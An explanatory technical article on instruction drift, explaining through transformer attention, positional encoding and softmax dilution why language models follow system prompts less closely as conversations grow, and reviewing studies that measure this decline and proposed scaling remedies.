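# Why a system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows: attention dilution, positional decay and recency bias

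## How does a system prompt reach words written thousands of tokens later?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer puts at the start of a language model's input to govern the whole conversation. It may set a persona, a format, a safety rule or a language. Models often follow it less closely as the conversation grows, even though its full text is still in the input. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured this decline over eight rounds of dialogue (a round is one message from each side) and called it instruction drift.

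Most of the proposed causes concern how a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current chatbots, carries information from early text to late text. Suppose a system prompt reads "answer only in French", but the user writes only in English. Six thousand tokens into the conversation, the user asks another question. For the first word of the reply to be in French, some mechanism must carry the instruction from the start of the input to the end.

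### From messages to a single sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The model outputs only these probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that using them to pick a token is a separate decision. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so a French reply of 200 tokens takes 200 such steps.

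A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as one string. Code called a chat template joins the messages. In a typical template printed in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), special tokens mark where each message begins, whose it is (system, user or assistant) and where it ends. The result is "a single flat token sequence". In the French example, the sequence starts with a system marker and the instruction, followed by the user's first English message, the first reply and all later rounds. It ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, which cues the model to write the next reply.

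Each developer chooses its own conventions for these markers and trains them into the model. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, a 2026 study of role labels, reports that different model families write the same role with entirely different special tokens. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), the developers of the Japanese model PLaMo 2 considered giving task instructions a higher-level role, like that of a system prompt, but decided to treat them as user input.

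### One attention head

The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which a stack of layers then updates. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. The original design, from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), applies the feed-forward network to each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions, so the system prompt can affect later text only through attention.

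Attention runs in units called heads. Let $h_j$ be the hidden state of token $j$ as it enters the layer, and let $t$ be the position whose hidden state the head is updating. The head multiplies hidden states by three learned matrices to get a query for position $t$, and a key and a value for every position $j$ up to $t$:

$$q_t = W_q h_t, \qquad k_j = W_k h_j, \qquad v_j = W_v h_j$$

It then scores each earlier token by how well its key matches the query. This raw score is the logit (a word that elsewhere often means the model's final scores for the next token):

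$$s_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the logits in a workable range. If the entries of both vectors were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$, so at $d = 64$ a typical logit would be eight times as large without the division.

A function called softmax turns the logits into attention weights, and the head's output is the sum of the values under those weights:

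$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{ti}}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j$$

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. Suppose a head scores four tokens, with a logit of 3 for "French" in the system prompt and 1 for each of three tokens of English chat. "French" gets a weight of about 0.71 and the others get about 0.10 each. The weight on "French" depends on the other tokens in the sum as much as on its own logit.

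The sums stop at $t$ because of the causal mask. Vaswani and colleagues set the logit of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero, so a prediction can depend only on what comes before it. Because the tokens of "answer only in French" come first, the mask also prevents later text from altering their hidden states, keys or values. Software computes these once and stores them. Li (2026) notes in the survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* that stored keys need no recalculation as the text grows, provided the position settings stay fixed. At token 6,000 the instruction's keys and values are the same as they were at token 60, but the query is different, the prompt is farther away, and the softmax includes more tokens.

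Distance affects the logit only because designers add position information. The logit as written above compares content and ignores the tokens' positions, so without a mask or position information, shuffling the input just shuffles the output in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added a position-dependent vector to each embedding. Many current models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys so that their match depends on how far apart they are.

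### Many heads, many layers

Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and so its own pattern of weights. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer and six layers in its decoder; GPT-3 has 96 layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently and add their results to the hidden state, which they call the residual stream. Whatever a head adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it. They also showed that a head's queries and keys determine which tokens it takes information from, while its value and output matrices determine what information it takes. A large weight on a token therefore doesn't determine how much of that token's content the head passes on.

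After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In the French example, that one vector must already contain everything the instruction contributes to the first word of the reply.

In the recurrent networks that transformers replaced, information from an early word had to pass through every word in between. Attention connects any two positions directly, so a system prompt can influence a word thousands of tokens later without going through those steps. Vaswani and colleagues gave this constant path length as a main reason for the design. They also noted that attention reduces "effective resolution" because each attention head averages over many positions.

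### No channel of its own

A standard transformer processes the system prompt as part of the conversation, not as settings stored above it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states formally that system text and user text go through the same embedding function, and that no type tag distinguishes them afterwards. The word "French" gets the same embedding in the system prompt as in a user's remark about French cheese. A trained model can still treat the two differently, because attention to the role markers can add information to the hidden states that follow, identifying them as system text. The model has to learn this behaviour, which relies on the same attention heads as everything else.

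Some researchers have changed the architecture to mark the role of tokens. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) describes segment embeddings, an extra input that labels every token with its role. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, so that instructions and data differ from the first layer on. Its tests covered only single exchanges, not long conversations. Both methods make system text easier to recognise, but it still competes with every other token for weight in the same softmax.

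A system prompt can influence a new token by two routes inside the model. In the direct route, an attention head at the new position puts weight on the prompt's tokens and adds their values to the new token's hidden state. In the indirect route, called relay, the head attends to an intermediate token that has already absorbed some of the prompt. For example, suppose the user wrote "bicycle" in the second round. In layer 3, a head at "bicycle" attends to the system prompt, and a little of the instruction enters that token's hidden state. In layer 10, a head at position 6,000 attends to "bicycle" and picks up some of that information. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) splits the output of every attention layer into these two parts. The first layer has no relay because later tokens have not yet absorbed anything from the prompt, and each further hop requires another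 layer.

Written text also carries the instruction's influence. Once the model has answered in French, the French words in the sequence would make more French likely even if no hidden state held any trace of the instruction. Xiang calls the text the exterior and the hidden state the interior, because anyone can read the first and only the network has the second. In the example, the exterior favours both languages, since the model's replies are in French and the user's messages are in English.

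### Three things that can fade

"The prompt is losing influence" can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own measurement.

Attention mass is the simplest. Li and colleagues add up the weights that a new token gives to all the tokens of the system prompt:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{j \in \text{prompt}} a_{tj}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and each head in each layer has its own value at every step. It covers only the direct path.

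A second meaning is the trace that the prompt leaves in the hidden state. To isolate it, Xiang runs the model twice with different prompts, say "answer only in French" and "answer only in German", and follows both with the same text. The prompt offset at layer $l$ is the difference between the two hidden states at the same point $t$ of that text:

$$\text{offset}_l(t) = h_l^{\text{German}}(t) - h_l^{\text{French}}(t)$$

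The superscripts indicate the prompt used in each run. The text after the prompt has to be the same in every run because, if each prompt produced its own reply, the hidden states would differ simply because one reply was in French and the other in German, and the comparison would not measure memory of the instruction. With identical text, any difference must come from the prompt, by the direct path or by relay.

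Users care about the third meaning, the effect on output, and one way to measure it is to look at the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues' benchmark includes the prompt "Always reply in French". They replace a user message with a test question (what do you do in London as a tourist?) and have a language detector estimate the probability that the answer is French. Xiang tested nearly the example used here, in 32 eight-turn conversations between a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and a user who wrote in English. In this small sample, the share of French fell slightly, from 0.90 in the first turn to between 0.81 and 0.87 afterwards, and 78% of the conversations stayed in French throughout.

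Probabilities offer a finer measure, because they can shift well before the chosen words do. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write the first 100 tokens of poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They then fed it the same poems after a prompt that asked for a rating, and compared each token's probability under the two prompts. The average gap was 0.034, against 0.010 when they only reworded the request for a poem. The gap was widest at the start and shrank as the poem went on, but in two of the five models they tried, it did not shrink to the level that rewording alone produces.

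The three measures need not change together. A head may put heavy weight on the marker that opens the system message and almost none on "French", so attention mass is high but little of the instruction is passed on. For this reason, Xiang warns that attention weights are a poor proxy for what the hidden state retains. A trace of the instruction in the hidden state may also have little effect on the output. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal state towards a chosen persona at every step, while varying how much of its own earlier text the model could attend to. The internal balance between push and response stayed about the same, but the writing broke into repetitive fragments with signs of the persona when the model could attend only to the previous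 token, and became gibberish when it could attend to none. The output can also keep following an instruction after both other measures have fallen, as when a model keeps writing French mainly because its last ten replies were French.

### Fading is not deletion

The prompt can also lose its influence because it is no longer in the input. Every transformer has a finite context window. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* describes each position as attending to at most a fixed number of preceding tokens, so older text drops out. LLaMA2-7B, one of the models that Li and colleagues studied, has a window of 4,096 tokens, so the French instruction would be gone by token 6,000 unless the software kept it in place. Chat applications also cut or summarise old messages to save room, and a summary might keep the user's questions about bicycles but leave out the French instruction.

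Deletion and fading look alike to a user, since in both cases the model starts to answer in English. After deletion, the prompt's keys are gone, so it receives exactly zero attention and can affect the output only through text already written under its influence. With fading, the keys and values are all still there, and we have to explain why they affect the output less. Anyone with a record of the exact token sequence that went into the model can tell which has happened.

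In sliding-window attention, a layer's softmax covers only the most recent tokens, even when the input is much longer. Once the system prompt falls outside that window, the layer can't attend to it directly, even though it is still in the input. The instruction can then reach later words only through intermediate tokens that carry its information forward, or through other layers that attend to the full sequence.

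## Does the system prompt lose its hold while it is still in the context?

In most models researchers have tested, the system prompt loses influence even while it is still in the context, but the amount varies widely. Over the same 20 rounds, compliance with one formatting rule fell from 60% to 10% in one model and stayed at 100% in another.

### Two chatbots and a probe question

In 2024, Li and colleagues set the pattern for later work by having two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other. One copy played the user and the other the assistant, each with its own system prompt. The prompts came from a set of 100 in five categories: answering in multiple-choice form, playing a character, keeping to an output format, remembering given facts and speaking a given language. Each prompt had its own probe question and scoring code, such as the London question and the language detector for the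 French prompt. Some probes were chosen to make the instruction harder to follow. For a prompt that told the model to always be joyful, the probe question was about its most disappointing experience, and the code measured the sentiment of the reply.

The two copies talked for eight rounds. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the user's message with the probe and had the assistant answer again. No probe stayed in the conversation, so earlier tests could not remind the assistant of its instruction.

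Li and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs of prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo-16k did better but still lost about 10%.

Li and colleagues also asked the assistant the partner's probe question, to check whether it had picked up the partner's instruction. The assistant had seen only the messages written under that instruction, never the instruction itself, yet it followed it more and more as the conversation went on. For example, an assistant told to answer in French might grow steadily more cheerful because its partner had been told to be joyful. To test whether the partner's instruction was displacing the assistant's own, they repeated the measurement with an empty system prompt for the partner, and concluded that the partner's instruction was not responsible for the drift.

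That control leaves one gap, because a partner with an empty prompt is still a chatbot, and the assistant could imitate its default style. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) object in *Persistent Personas?* that experiments of this kind don't separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effects of two models talking to each other.

### A hundred rounds with a scripted user

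Luz de Araujo and colleagues replaced the second chatbot with a fixed list of user messages. They gave seven models a system message that assigned one of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat, and ran each dialogue for over 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, and others were ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each one.

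A judge model rated the characters' knowledge, style and whether they stayed in character. All three ratings fell in both kinds of dialogue, and they fell further in dialogues with ordinary requests, even after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. Deletion of the system prompt can't explain the decline, because the longest dialogue filled less than three quarters of any model's context window. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some of it.

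The models drifted back to their default behaviour. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran each model without a persona as a baseline, and in a personality test the persona models' answers moved away from the persona and towards that baseline. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the persona models from the baseline. Some of these changes were improvements. At the start, models with a persona were more willing than the baseline to answer harmful questions, and they refused more of them as the persona faded.

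In IFBench, one of the test sets, the final message contained a new constraint, such as using at least four different coordinating conjunctions. Accuracy fluctuated, mostly within statistical error, although it tended downwards in the dialogues made of ordinary requests. Long conversations seem to weaken mainly the model's adherence to the old instruction. If they weakened all instruction following equally, IFBench accuracy should have fallen along with adherence to the persona.

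### Rules that a program can check

Ratings of a persona depend on a judge's opinion. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, avoided this with VerIFY, a dataset of 28 instructions that a program can mark as followed or broken. Thirteen concern style, such as starting every response with "Indeed". The other 15, which they class as security and alignment, mostly ban a word or a letter. The instruction is in the first user message, not in a system prompt, so VerIFY measures how an early instruction's influence changes over a conversation but doesn't test whether the special status of system text makes a difference.

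Between the instruction and the final test question, the researchers inserted ready-made trivia questions with answers or everyday dialogue. With trivia, conversations of 10, 25 and 50 rounds averaged about 900, 2,300 and 4,700 tokens, which is short by current standards. Compliance still fell between 10 and 50 rounds, from 70% to 56% in Gemma 2 27B, from 62.5% to 49% in Llama 3 70B and from 47% to 38% in Llama 3 8B. Gemma 7B barely changed (39% to 35%), but it had followed few of the style rules to begin with.

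Robinette and colleagues also ran the test with no instruction, and those scores change the initial impression that the style rules fade and the bans hold. The table gives compliance in percent at 10 and 50 rounds, with trivia as the filler.

| Model | Style, instruction given | Style, no instruction | Security and alignment, instruction given | Security and alignment, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
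| Gemma 7B | 8 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 65 → 61 | 61 → 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68 → 42 | 2 → 2 | 72 → 69 | 63 → 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19 → 6 | 2 → 6 | 71 → 65 | 60 → 58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 → 28 | 6 → 3 | 78 → 68 | 65 → 63 |

A model that hasn't been told a word is banned will usually avoid it anyway, so it scores around 60% without the instruction. In Llama 3 70B, the security and alignment instructions added 13 points at 10 rounds but only 5 at 50, so they had lost most of their effect even though the model still scored 68%. In Llama 3 8B, the style instructions no longer had a measurable effect at 50 rounds.

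The content of the intervening replies mattered even more than their number. Most of the trivia answers didn't follow the instruction, because their writers had never seen it. When the researchers rewrote these answers to follow the instruction, Llama 3 70B complied 83% of the time at 10 rounds and 78% at 50, but compliance fell from 59% to 16% when the answers were rewritten to break it.

### Which rules fade

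Results for single rules are more informative than averages over many. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules, of which three required something and five prohibited something. The models read the rules from a file in the second round of a scripted session about a failing web application. In a later round, from the 5th to the 25th, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against every rule. The table shows the percentage of compliance in rounds 5 and 25 for the four models with results for each rule. Each figure is based on about 30 trials.

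| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 397B | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
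| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

In Gamage's table, one prohibition fades badly in two models and noisily in a third, another fades in one model, and the other three stay at 87% or above throughout. These results support a narrower claim than Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. The two prohibitions that fade are against bullet points and code blocks, which chatbots normally use in technical reports, so a model has to overcome a strong habit every time it follows them. Avoiding "however" is much easier. This explanation would also fit the loss of personas, which require a model to depart from its usual manner in every sentence, but none of these studies varied the strength of the habit while keeping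 the rule the same.

Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in these trials. Gamage doesn't know why, but suggests that its training, its architecture or the software that served it may be the reason. For eight other models, Gamage recorded only whether a report broke at least one rule. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3% of trials at round 5 and 47% at round 25. GPT-4.1 showed no clear trend, with 10% at round 5, 33% at round 20 and 3% at round 25. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule every time, so this measure couldn't show whether it got worse.

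A further comparison suggests that length isn't the whole cause. Adding roughly 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break rules more often. When Gamage replaced the descriptions with a similar amount of neutral material, the neutral material reproduced 38% of the effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama.

### Newer models

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest proprietary models in any of these studies, and two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek always played the friend, who asked short follow-up questions. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them the student's. After every four messages, four models that had not seen the persona prompt rated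 how strongly the latest messages showed 18 symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

The study covered 1,200 conversations. The researchers could insert reminders or corrections in 1,000 of them. In the other 200, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 and was still falling at the end. It fell fastest at the start. The fitted rate after the eighth turn was 2.4 points every four turns, which implies that about 8 of the 20 points had been lost by then.

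This is a large effect in recent models, but the measure counts only symptoms visible in the last four messages. A student who has already told the friend about a lost worksheet and moved on to the chemistry lesson would get a lower score without forgetting anything. The study has no human conversations to show how much such changes of topic would lower the score. They probably don't explain the whole decline, since putting the persona description back into the context slowed it. Leins and colleagues also chose moderate and strong ADHD personas because earlier work had found a decline in those and little in weaker ones, so their result indicates how far a persona can fade but gives little idea of how often this happens.

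*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-round conversations, found a gentler decline. Accuracy fell consistently even when the model had only one constraint to follow, given in the first round. But it fell by at most 12% in this and two other set-ups, and was still fairly high at round 50. Models had more trouble with constraints that accumulated over the conversation than with constraints they received all at once.

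### Knowing the rule and breaking it

A model that breaks an early instruction may still have access to it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) found that models developing ideas over several turns under fixed constraints could restate those constraints on request while violating them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) likewise treats failures in long dialogues where the user applies ordinary social pressure as failures to apply information, not to access it. Leins and colleagues cite similar results for personas, where a model may describe its character accurately when asked while its spontaneous behaviour drifts away from it.

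The account of attention in the previous section suggests one reason. A question about the rules produces queries that match the keys of the rules. A request for a shortbread recipe is less likely to produce queries that match the keys of a persona, so the same prompt may get a large weight in the first case and a small one in the second. None of these experiments measured attention, so this is a guess. If it is right, a successful recall test can't show that an instruction still governs behaviour.

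### Does the drift level off?

The studies so far mostly report decline. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level. They give a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, the same conversation history and compare their probabilities for the next token. Let $q_t$ be the test model's probabilities in round $t$ and $p_t$ the reference model's. The gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

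$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y) \log \frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as the test model favours tokens that GPT-4.1 considers unlikely. Dongre and colleagues then describe how the gap changes from one round to the next:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change, which may depend on how large the gap already is, $\eta_t$ is bounded random noise, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of any reminder. If a large gap tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow, the process has an equilibrium $D^*$ at which the average change is zero. To estimate it, they fit a straight line to the changes:

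$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t, \qquad D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, $a$ was 15.5 and $b$ was −1.05, so the estimated equilibrium is about 14.8.

These figures come from a rewriting task. The system prompt required three bullet points, an academic tone and a limited length. Over eight rounds, the user asked for changes that conflicted with these instructions, starting with a more conversational tone and then a personal anecdote. The gap fluctuated around a different level for each model and did not grow steadily, even as the pressure increased.

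The second test used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. The models under test played the customers, each with a fixed goal and a personality. The gap again stayed within a narrow range, and in some cases shrank slightly.

These null results are useful, but they only partly support the equilibrium theory. Rearranging the fitted line gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t + \eta_t$, where $b$ is the slope. When $b$ is −1, the next gap is a constant plus noise, whatever the current gap is. The fitted slopes without reminders were −0.96 for GPT-4.1 compared with itself, −1.05 for LLaMA-3.1-70B and −1.43 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Steady growth would have given a slope near zero, so the fits do count against runaway drift over eight rounds. But random variation around a flat line would also give a slope near −1, with no force pulling the model back towards its goal. Eight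 rounds also provide only seven changes to fit. The paper also gives the average gap for LLaMA-3.1-8B as 5.8 in one table and 0.42 in another, without explaining the difference.

Compliance can also fall while the gap stays flat. GPT-4.1 receives the same conversation as the test model, so if requests for informality move both models away from the academic tone by the same amount, the gap between them doesn't change. Compliance can also be stable without being good. In τ-bench without reminders, a judge model gave the simulated customers average scores between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 for keeping to their profile and goal.

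If a model drifts back to its default behaviour, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues found, the drift must level off once the prompt has lost all its effect. It is unclear whether it stops before then. Leins and colleagues saw no plateau by turn 28, and suggest, without having tested it, that the kind of conversation may explain why their result differs from that of Dongre and colleagues. In a customer-service task, the other party keeps asking about the flight or the order, which brings the goal back into recent text, whereas the friend in the ADHD conversations never restated the persona.

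## Why does a longer context dilute attention to the prompt?

Every new message adds tokens to an attention head's softmax, while the system prompt stays the same size. Because the attention weights must sum to one, the prompt's share falls unless its logits rise relative to those of the other tokens. This effect, called attention dilution, follows from the softmax formula and would occur even if attention didn't depend on distance.

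### The prompt's share

Suppose a head gives every token the same logit. With $P$ tokens in the prompt and $t$ tokens after it, the attention mass on the prompt is

$$\pi = \frac{P}{P+t}$$

Now suppose each prompt token has a logit that is $g$ higher than that of each later token. It then counts $e^g$ times as much in the softmax:

$$\pi = \frac{P e^g}{P e^g + t}$$

At $g = 3$, $e^g$ is about 20, so a 500-token prompt receives about as much attention as 10,000 ordinary tokens. The table shows the share of attention such a prompt receives for three values of $g$.

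| Logit advantage $g$ | 2,000 later tokens | 20,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 83% | 33% | 9% |
| 6.9 | 99.6% | 96% | 83% |

A constant advantage delays the loss but doesn't prevent it. The ratio of the prompt's share to everything else's is $Pe^g/t$, which halves whenever $t$ doubles, whatever $g$ is. Solving for $g$ gives the advantage that a head needs to hold a given share:

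$$g = \ln\frac{t}{P} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The prompt's advantage $g$ must rise from 3 to about 6.9 for the prompt to keep 83% of the attention as the later text grows from 2,000 to 100,000 tokens. The required advantage grows with the logarithm of the later text's length, by about 0.7 for each doubling. A standard transformer has no built-in mechanism that raises $g$ as the text gets longer. The prompt's keys don't change, so $g$ can grow only if later queries match them better or match the other text worse.

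Real logits differ from token to token, but the formula stays exact for one head at one step if $g$ compares averages of $e^s$, where $s$ is the logit:

$$g = \ln\big(\text{mean of } e^{s} \text{ over the prompt}\big) - \ln\big(\text{mean of } e^{s} \text{ over later tokens}\big)$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so high logits dominate these averages. A later token whose logit is 10 above its neighbours' gets about 22,000 times the weight of each one, so a few such tokens can take more weight from the prompt than a long stretch of unrelated chat.

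Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, proved that a longer context can dilute attention to a single target token. If at least $m$ other tokens have logits no more than $\Delta$ below the target's, the target's attention weight is at most $1/(1 + me^{-\Delta})$. When a constant fraction of the context stays that close, the weight goes to zero as the context grows. They also asked Qwen3 models to find the same one-line bug as the surrounding code grew from 5 to 10,000 lines, and accuracy fell sharply. This is consistent with dilution, but longer code also contains more lines that could plausibly be the bug, which makes the task harder too.

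### Dilution in the limit

Could a head have such a large advantage that dilution never matters? Not at every length, because logits have an upper limit. Most current models normalise each hidden state to a fixed length before computing queries and keys, so the learned matrices cap how large their dot product can get. If every logit lies between $-B$ and $B$, each prompt token contributes at most $e^B$ to the softmax, and each of the $P+t$ tokens in the denominator contributes at least $e^{-B}$. The prompt's share therefore satisfies

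$$\pi \le \frac{P e^{2B}}{P+t}$$

Xiang uses this bound as the first step in a theorem about how the prompt's trace fades from the hidden state. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) had already proved the general result, which they call dispersion, in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. If logits are bounded, the weight on every token shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. They also showed that logits are always bounded in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because the embeddings come from a finite set and neither the feed-forward layers nor the weighted averages of attention can move the vectors outside a bounded region. So for any threshold, there is a context length beyond which no token's weight exceeds it in any head that attends to the whole context.

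That length can be very large. The factor $e^{2B}$ assumes the worst case. A tighter bound replaces $2B$ with the actual spread $\Delta$ between a query's highest and lowest logits, but even then it drops below 100% only once the context has more than $Pe^\Delta$ tokens. When Veličković and colleagues ran Gemma 2B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.7 across heads and reached 14.8 in one of them. With a 500-token prompt, the bound would drop below 100% after about 150,000 tokens for the average spread and after more than a billion for the largest.

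Xiang's measurements show that training causes much of this. In Pythia-160m, a small research model, the median spread was about 2 before training, so the bound would become informative after a few thousand tokens. After training, the median was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3, which raises that threshold above ten billion tokens, and at least 69 in the deep layers. Trained heads can be so sharp that the lemma rules out nothing in a conversation of 6,000 tokens, or even a million. But a wide spread doesn't mean that the prompt gets most of the attention, because the highest logit may belong to a token outside the prompt. At practical lengths, the prompt's share of attention depends on $g$.

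Veličković and colleagues also showed dispersion in a model small enough to inspect. It had a single attention head and learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On larger sets, the head's attention weight spread over more and more items, and accuracy fell.

| Items in the set | 16 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 81.3% | 53.8% | 22.6% | 12.4% |

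The items came from the same distribution at every set size, so the runners-up in a larger set are also closer to the maximum. The decline therefore reflects both more competitors and stronger ones.

### Making the logits grow with length

If the required advantage grows with the logarithm of the length, a model could multiply its logits by a factor that grows the same way. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, proposed exactly that. Scalable-Softmax replaces $e$ with a power of the context length $n$:

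$$a_i = \frac{n^{s z_i}}{\sum_j n^{s z_j}} = \frac{e^{(s \ln n) z_i}}{\sum_j e^{(s \ln n) z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $s$ is a number each head learns. If the top logit exceeds all the others by more than $1/s$, its weight approaches 1 as the context grows. If all the logits lie within $1/s$ of each other, the weights flatten out as before. In Nakanishi's example, one token has a logit of 3 and all the others have −2. Under ordinary softmax, the first token's weight is 13% among 1,000 tokens and 1.5% among 10,000. With $s = 0.43$, Scalable-Softmax keeps its weight above 99.9% in both cases. The multiplier has no upper limit, so the bounded-logit lemma no longer applies.

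The logarithm came from an experiment as well as from the algebra. Nakanishi trained a 162-million-parameter model with a separate learned multiplier for each context length up to 1,024 tokens, and the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve.

Nakanishi then trained models of the same size with each kind of softmax, and hid a sentence such as "The special magic Tokyo number is: 8106422" in a long text. The standard model failed beyond short contexts, while the Scalable-Softmax model still found the number at about ten times the training length. At 8,000 tokens, even the standard model's most attentive head put almost no weight on the number. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the models differed only in how they turned logits into weights. But Nakanishi had also changed the rotary position encoding of both models by a factor of 50 without retraining them, and the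 standard model got worse even on short texts. Some of its failure at 8,000 tokens may therefore come from that change and not from dilution. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) later found that Scalable-Softmax helped models handle longer texts with almost every position encoding tested. Outside language, *TabICLv2* (2026), which presents a model for data tables, also treats fading attention as a problem and focuses on temperature scaling as the remedy.

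Sharpening a model's attention after training works less well than training it that way. When Nakanishi switched a trained model to Scalable-Softmax, retrieval improved but stayed far below that of a model trained with it from the start. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) divided all the logits of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.9, which makes every head slightly sharper. Accuracy on long-context questions fell, and they suggest this was because the rest of the network had adapted to the original sharpness. Sharpening also can't help when the wrong item has the highest logit. Veličković and colleagues adjusted the sharpness of their small model according to how spread out its attention weights were, and accuracy at 16,384 items rose only from 12.4% to 14.0%.

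Length-dependent scaling also doesn't necessarily remove dilution completely. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) reports that Qwen multiplies logits by roughly $\ln n / \ln n_{\text{train}}$ once the context exceeds the training length $n_{\text{train}}$, which is 8,192 tokens for Qwen-7B-Chat. At 100,000 later tokens, this factor is about 1.28. It would raise the prompt's logit advantage from 3 to 3.8 and a 500-token prompt's share of attention from 9% to 19%, still far below the 83% it had at the start.

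### How fast must they grow?

Researchers have since derived several growth rates. In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified model in which every token matches itself perfectly and matches all others equally well. They proved that a multiplier proportional to $\ln n$ marks the boundary between two failures. If the constant of proportionality is too small, attention becomes uniform, and if it is too large, each token attends only to itself. When the logits are instead drawn independently from a bell curve, the boundary is at $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

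In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the keys at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. A longer context then brings keys ever closer to the query, and they found that the multiplier must grow as $n^{2/(d-1)}$. In 64 dimensions, the multiplier grows by only about 8% for each tenfold increase in length, so over practical lengths this power law can grow more slowly than the logarithm.

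Hayase and Karakida trace these disagreements to how many competitors lie close to the top logit. Let $N(x)$ be the number of tokens whose logits are within $x$ of the highest, including the highest itself. The multiplier at which attention starts to concentrate has the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{x>0} \frac{\ln N(x)}{x}$$

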